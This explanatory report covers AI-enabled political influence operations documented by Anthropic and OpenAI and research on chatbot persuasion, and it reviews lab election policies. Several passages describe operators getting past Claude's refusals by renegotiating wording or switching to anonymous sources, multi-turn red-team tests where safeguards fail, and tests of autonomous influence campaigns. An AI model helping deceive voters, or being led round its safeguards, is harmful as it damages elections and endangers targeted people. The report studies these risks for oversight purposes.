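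Anthropic traced one such account to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The agency used Claude to write and rewrite news for about 70 fake local news sites, each paired with an X account. More than 250 other fake accounts commented on the stories. Claude sometimes rewrote the same story with opposite slants for different audiences. Anthropic says it stopped the network before it could build a real audience, but by then the sites had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages.

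A technology company in Istanbul used Claude to build a platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia. The platform combined census data and millions of voter records for all 222 constituencies with about 1,000 fake X accounts. Operators could set how many artificial views a politician received, and one request was for a million for the prime minister. In Bangladesh, one man rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce invented news for rural supporters of the Awami League, a party then out of power. He wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". He used a program to request batches of 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 image prompts.

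The case Anthropic documents most fully from prompt to audience concerns Moldova, which held a parliamentary election on September 28, 2025. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used Claude to turn local news, polling data and the opposition's social media posts into articles in Russian. These appeared on Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and on RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency, and other outlets repeated them so that the stories seemed independently confirmed. Before the vote, the same person spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu.

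Anthropic then searched public sources for text Claude had written. It found one exact match, a Telegram post with about 2,090 views. It also found similar headlines on RIA Novosti, which other pro-Kremlin publications had picked up, so the 2,090 views are a minimum for the material as a whole. Anthropic doesn't say whether the Telegram post was about Sandu or the election, and it can't tell what share of the outlets' work passed through Claude. These figures aren't enough to estimate any effect on the vote.

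Anthropic gave the Moldovan case no Breakout rating. The only one of the nine to reach Category Four was a Russian operation in the Central African Republic, which broadcast its material daily on Radio Lengo Songo. The Wagner Group created and funded that station in 2017, according to the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner. Local news outlets also carried the material, but much of its reach came from the station, which existed years before the operation used Claude.

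### How Claude does in Anthropic's tests

In April 2026 Anthropic published results from a test of whether its models refuse harmful requests and help with legitimate ones. Half of the 600 prompts were harmful, such as requests for election misinformation, and half were legitimate, such as requests for campaign material or civic education. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 100 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 99.8 percent, or about one mistake.

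Scores fell when Anthropic simulated whole conversations in which someone worked towards an influence operation step by step. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94 percent of the time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 90 percent of the time. These tests probably better reflect how determined users behave. In the Malaysian case, Claude identified a dossier as political defamation, but the user negotiated milder wording and carried on. In the Central African Republic case, the operator asked Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would target them. Claude refused, and the operator switched to anonymous sources. The test scores don't account for Anthropic's monitoring of live use, but a person who gets through only one time in ten can keep trying.

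Before releasing Opus 4.7 and a more capable model, Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested for the first time whether a model could plan and run an influence campaign from start to finish without human prompting. Its latest models refused nearly every task when safeguards were on. When safeguards were removed, only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half the tasks. Anthropic judged that both would still need substantial human direction in practice. It did not publish the number of tasks or say what counted as completing one, so "more than half" is hard to interpret.

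The results for current models may not apply to older ones that customers can still use. In October 2026 a journalist found that an older Claude model's election safeguards could fail.

### What the companies can't see

Each lab watches only its own customers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that this kind of activity is seldom limited to one platform and sometimes involves several AI models. Anthropic found its Kenyan case through a tip from OpenAI about people who had returned to ChatGPT after a ban, and the Central African one through a tip from All Eyes on Wagner. Such cooperation helps, but the need for it suggests that the labs miss operations when nobody tips them off. According to Bode and Groome's *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (2026), the researchers Isabel Linzer and Lia Merivaki see a growing need for coordination among AI companies, election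 officials and civil society.

Models that anyone can download are a larger gap, because an operator can run them on private computers where no company sees the prompts. OpenAI learned of one such effort in China because someone tied to law enforcement used ChatGPT to edit status reports. The reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run AI models, according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026). If that person had edited the reports with a Chinese model too, OpenAI might never have known about the effort. The 30 operations OpenAI has exposed therefore include only people who were willing to use an American company's chatbot and got caught.

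The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found, so they can't show how common each kind of abuse is. OpenAI's choice to publish *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* in June 2026 deserves particular scrutiny. The report covers two groups of accounts. One blamed data centres for higher electricity bills, and the other attacked US technology policy and had links to accounts spreading false claims of a ChatGPT data breach. OpenAI found little engagement and no spread beyond the operations' own activity.

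OpenAI needs data centres and sells ChatGPT, so in exposing these campaigns it was also defending its commercial interests. It acknowledged that the public's concerns about energy prices were real and that the debate was legitimate. It said it published because the campaigns reveal something about the intentions of Chinese operators, which is a fair reason.

*Maps Without Destinations* (2026), from the French business school think tank SKEMA Publika, argues that the only rigorous measure of influence is a change in behaviour compared with what would probably have happened otherwise, so views and shares of an operation's posts matter only if they help to estimate that change. By this measure, a private message that persuades its one recipient could have more influence than a post that a million people scroll past.

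*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* makes a related criticism of the Breakout Scale, which works better for operations that seek virality than for those that don't need a wide audience. Anthropic said in April 2025 that investigators needed new frameworks for operations built on relationships, and its later report describes one such operation. People linked to the exiled Iranian opposition group MEK had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and copy his style. They then used Claude to hold live political conversations with his contacts, who, as far as Anthropic knows, did not know they were being deceived. Anthropic rated the operation Category Two, although this kind of deception could be dangerous for someone inside Iran.

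Nimmo replies that investigators rarely know what an operation is trying to achieve, and that he designed the scale to work from public evidence as soon as a post appears. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* presents it as a way to gauge impact without measuring changes in people's behaviour. That seems reasonable for deciding which operation to deal with first, but neither a low rating nor a high one can establish whether an operation changed anyone's mind.

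### Did AI affect the 2024 elections?

Before the 2024 vote, experts warned that it would be the "first AI election", with a flood of deepfakes and fabricated evidence of fraud, according to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026). Many researchers later concluded that the effect had been small. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton reviewed 78 election deepfakes from that year and found no deceptive intent in half of them. They argued that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI, and that political misinformation depends more on demand for it than on the tools for producing it.

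OpenAI's reports give this position some support. The company described the two operations it reported in October 2026 as similar to complex influence operations from before AI, except that AI made some of the work easier. It compared Dark Clark's fake think tank to a fake news outlet that Russians set up in 2020, before ChatGPT.

Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, partly agrees. He told NPR that the Russians were using AI as a shortcut and that this helped get them caught. But he thought the Iranians gained more, because ChatGPT gave them prose authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which an Iranian operation would have struggled to produce a few years earlier.

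I think the sceptics are probably right about 2024. Their case is weaker as a forecast, because the argument that deception was already easy applies better to a crude fake picture than to 15 months of publishable articles in a foreign language. But the hoax behind OpenAI's highest rating relied on an email to schools in Peru that anyone with good Spanish could have written.

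## How do the labs treat persuasion and lasting harm to public knowledge?

People who rely on AI assistants for years may get worse at working out what is true. Researchers call this epistemic harm, meaning damage to people's ability, alone or together, to form true and well-founded beliefs. It is harder to deal with than a wrong deadline or a network of fake accounts, which can be corrected or shut down.

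Google DeepMind's researchers treated the subject at length in April 2024 in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), which discusses software that plans and carries out a series of actions for its user. The paper has 57 authors, according to beSpacific's *Considering the Ethics of AI Assistants*. Most worked at Google, and the rest came mainly from universities. It is a research paper and Google is not bound by it, although the company has publicised it. Nearly a year later, Google Workspace published an interview with the lead author, Iason Gabriel, for its business customers in *Thinking through the ethics of AI assistants* (2025).

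### What Google's researchers feared

The paper's chapter on misinformation describes four risks. People may come to trust an assistant as they would a friend and believe its mistakes. An assistant trained to please may learn to tell people what they already think, which would entrench their views and leave citizens with fewer shared facts. Large amounts of easily produced, plausible text could make reliable information harder to find, and if everyone gets their information through a few assistants, they may all encounter the same ideas. Finally, propagandists could use assistants to influence voters gradually, in private conversations that outsiders can't see.

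Two of these fears imply opposite effects. People's beliefs should drift apart if assistants tailor their answers to each user, but become more alike if everyone gets the same information. Both could happen at once, for example if everyone gets the same few facts slanted differently for each user, but the chapter doesn't say which effect would be stronger.

Most of the chapter is argument, as its frequent use of "may" and "could" shows. The authors drew most of their evidence from related subjects. Studies had found that people more readily believe claims from friends and family, and the authors inferred that people would also believe an assistant they had grown close to. They had direct evidence that AI-written arguments could shift opinions on matters such as assault weapons and parental leave. They also cited a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate in which a model wrote persuasive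 misinformation in 78 of 100 cases. They attributed this result to language models in general, but the chatbot tested was Google's own Bard. The test showed that Bard would write misinformation but did not show whether people would believe it.

The authors acknowledged that researchers had not settled whether online misinformation changes political beliefs, and they cited work that found no measurable effect of recommendation algorithms on people's politics.

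The misinformation chapter says little about benefits. Elsewhere, Gabriel and his co-authors suggest that assistants could help people find common ground they couldn't find before, or help users keep to their long-term goals.

They suggest that developers could limit personalisation, make assistants cite sources, test them for ideological bias and report the harms they cause. Companies could also restrict political uses, though the authors note critics' argument that similar bans on social media advertising favour incumbents who already have money and attention. The chapter on influence adds that developers could train an assistant to tell users when and how it is trying to influence them.

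Google's elections page for 2026 reflects little of this. Bernard found that the page doesn't discuss political bias or safeguards on what Gemini generates. He also found that a recent Google bulletin on influence operations mentioned no campaigns that used the company's own generative AI. Google may have found none, but readers can't tell from the bulletin whether it looked, and its own researchers had recommended reporting harms publicly.

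Outsiders have mostly catalogued or discussed the paper rather than tested its claims. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2026) lists the paper as the repository's twenty-fourth framework of AI risks. Tech Policy Press, quoted by beSpacific, said that the paper "speculates" about the risks of products that Google and other companies want to build. That was fair in 2024, but researchers have since tested some of the speculation.

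### How well chatbots persuade

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study supported by the UK AI Security Institute, reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a persuader. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI model. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

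The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved people 8.3 points relative to the comparison group, and the AI models moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent across the groups of human persuaders.

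The models' advantage seems to come from volume. Their messages averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, it was only as persuasive as debaters who had since been coached. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits and about 12 with them. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

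Participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied or made things up (correlation 0.05), which supports the fear that people will believe an assistant's mistakes. This didn't depend on friendship, since these were single conversations with a median length of 14 minutes.

The fear of personalised propaganda has less support. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a 2025 study of 19 models and 707 political issues, compared ways of making a chatbot persuasive. Simon (2026) reports in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that using many facts worked well and tailoring the message to the listener added little.

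The effects also fade. Hackenburg and his co-authors contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the fourth experiment, measured against the comparison group, an AI had raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as professional canvassers had. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

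### What happens outside the laboratory

People in these experiments were paid to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested conditions closer to ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. The first group had a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second had an unmodified chatbot, and the third had an unmodified chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

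Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation.

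This is the best available test of Google's fourth risk, that a chatbot could gradually nudge people's views in private conversations. The result is reassuring but doesn't rule the risk out. The chatbot argued only when its one topic arose naturally, so the small average effect could mean that people resisted the arguments or that they seldom encountered them. An operator who slanted answers on many subjects for years would have more opportunities to persuade people. A 1-point shift caused by a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could also matter in a close election, although such a widespread slant would be harder to hide.

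Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for signs of AI persuasion in the midterms and found almost none. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters reported that 1.7 percent of them responded and that 10 to 20 percent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, or two or three of every 1,000 people targeted. Tadepalli also notes that Republicans paid for about 90 percent of the AI-generated ads and then did worse than the polls had predicted. This evidence is weaker, because many things affect an election and ads don't show how persuasive a conversation with AI is.

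Campaigns may still find the technology worth buying. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. Simon cites an estimate that, once a campaign has paid to reach people, chatbots cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving would be useful to a campaign but not revolutionary.

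None of these experiments tests whether assistants entrench people's views over years or make public information more uniform. These two concerns come closest to lasting harm to public knowledge, and a change in one person's opinion after one conversation is poor evidence about either.

### Correcting false beliefs

Chatbots' ability to persuade might also help correct false beliefs. *Just the Facts* (2026) tests why conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories by changing one feature of the chatbot at a time. A version that supplied relevant facts and counterarguments, but had no instruction to persuade, reduced belief by 11.6 points on average, about as much as the standard persuasive version. A version told to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument reduced belief much less.

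This supports the labs' claim that accurate assistants can help the public. The helpful chatbot worked without manipulating anyone, mostly by doing what an ordinary assistant does when it answers a question with relevant evidence. But Hackenburg and his co-authors cite other experiments in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs. People seem to be poor at noticing when a chatbot's claims are false, so the benefit depends on those claims being accurate.

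Warnings may help people resist AI persuasion. The same researchers say that labeling a message as AI-written hasn't been found to make it less persuasive. Telling people that a chatbot intends to persuade them looks more promising. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a July 2026 experiment in which 1,500 people in Britain talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Disclosing this intent made the chatbot less persuasive. In *Just the Facts*, however, a similar warning did not detectably weaken the effect on conspiracy beliefs.

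The two experiments differed in too many ways to establish that warnings weaken advocacy but leave factual correction intact, and the conspiracy result is also compatible with warnings making correction modestly less effective. Still, the experiments give more support to the proposal in Google's paper that an assistant should announce its attempts to influence people than to the more common practice of labelling content as AI-made.

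### What political campaigns may do with the models

OpenAI banned campaign applications in 2024. Its position has since become more permissive, even as researchers have found that chatbots are very persuasive in conversation. Its plan for the 2026 midterms leaves room for campaign work directed by people, but prohibits "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. OpenAI also refused political advertising during the 2026 campaign, citing the same concern about scale.

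The new line is defensible because the persuasive power that Hackenburg and his co-authors measured came from long, live conversations. A volunteer who asks ChatGPT to tidy up a leaflet gains little of that power, but a program that holds such conversations with a million voters could gain much more.

OpenAI's formal usage policy didn't match its election plan. When Bernard compared them in June 2026, the policy still banned "any use" for political campaigning. Under that wording the volunteer with the leaflet was breaking the rules, while the election plan suggested that she wasn't. This was a poor way to protect elections, because the ban would have deterred cautious campaigns but not less scrupulous ones.

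Anthropic dropped its blanket ban on campaign and lobbying content in a policy revision that took effect in September 2025. The company said users had complained that the ban also got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. It kept its prohibitions on deception, disrupting democratic processes and targeting voters. In its April 2026 tests, Anthropic applied the revised policy by counting requests for campaign material as legitimate.

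In November 2026 Anthropic also narrowed its ban on targeting. The finding that tailoring messages makes them only slightly more persuasive gives some support for this change. But targeting also means choosing whom to contact, and someone who wants to keep particular people from voting needs a list of them more than a persuasive message.

### Persuasion in the safety frameworks

Besides usage policies, the labs publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for in their own models and what they will do if they find them.

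OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. In 2024 OpenAI rated GPT-4o "low" in every category except persuasion, where it narrowly reached "medium". In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the list. It had decided to reserve the framework for severe harm and judged that persuasion didn't meet the criteria. It defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would address the risk of persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its ban on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse.

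Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that detects political deepfakes, told Fortune that the change was a mistake given how persuasive the models were becoming. Experiments since then support his premise. The eight-week study gives OpenAI's decision some support, since a capability that barely works unless people agree to a debate is hard to compare with a biological weapon. But OpenAI has since relaxed its campaigning rule, one of the substitutes it offered for tracking persuasion. Because persuasion is no longer a tracked category, the framework doesn't require OpenAI to measure how persuasive a new model is before releasing it, and the public comparison of seven models came from academics.

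Google DeepMind moved in the other direction in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The new threshold covers a model that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as the likely result. The term "manipulation" follows a distinction in the company's 2024 paper between rational persuasion, which gives people reasons they can assess, and manipulation, which typically bypasses their reasoning. A chatbot that gives someone a large number of claims, a few of them false, doesn't fit neatly into either category. The paper's definition would probably count this as manipulation, because it includes misrepresenting information, but a test for flattery or emotional pressure could miss it.

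The two companies' views are closer than their lists suggest. OpenAI said many of the problems with AI persuasion need society-wide solutions. According to Ars Technica, Google DeepMind regarded manipulation as a slow-moving threat that existing social defences could largely handle. Ars Technica commented that this might assume too much of people. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) offers some hope for education as one such defence. Another is the public's ability to notice when a chatbot is making things up, but participants in Hackenburg's experiments showed almost no such ability.
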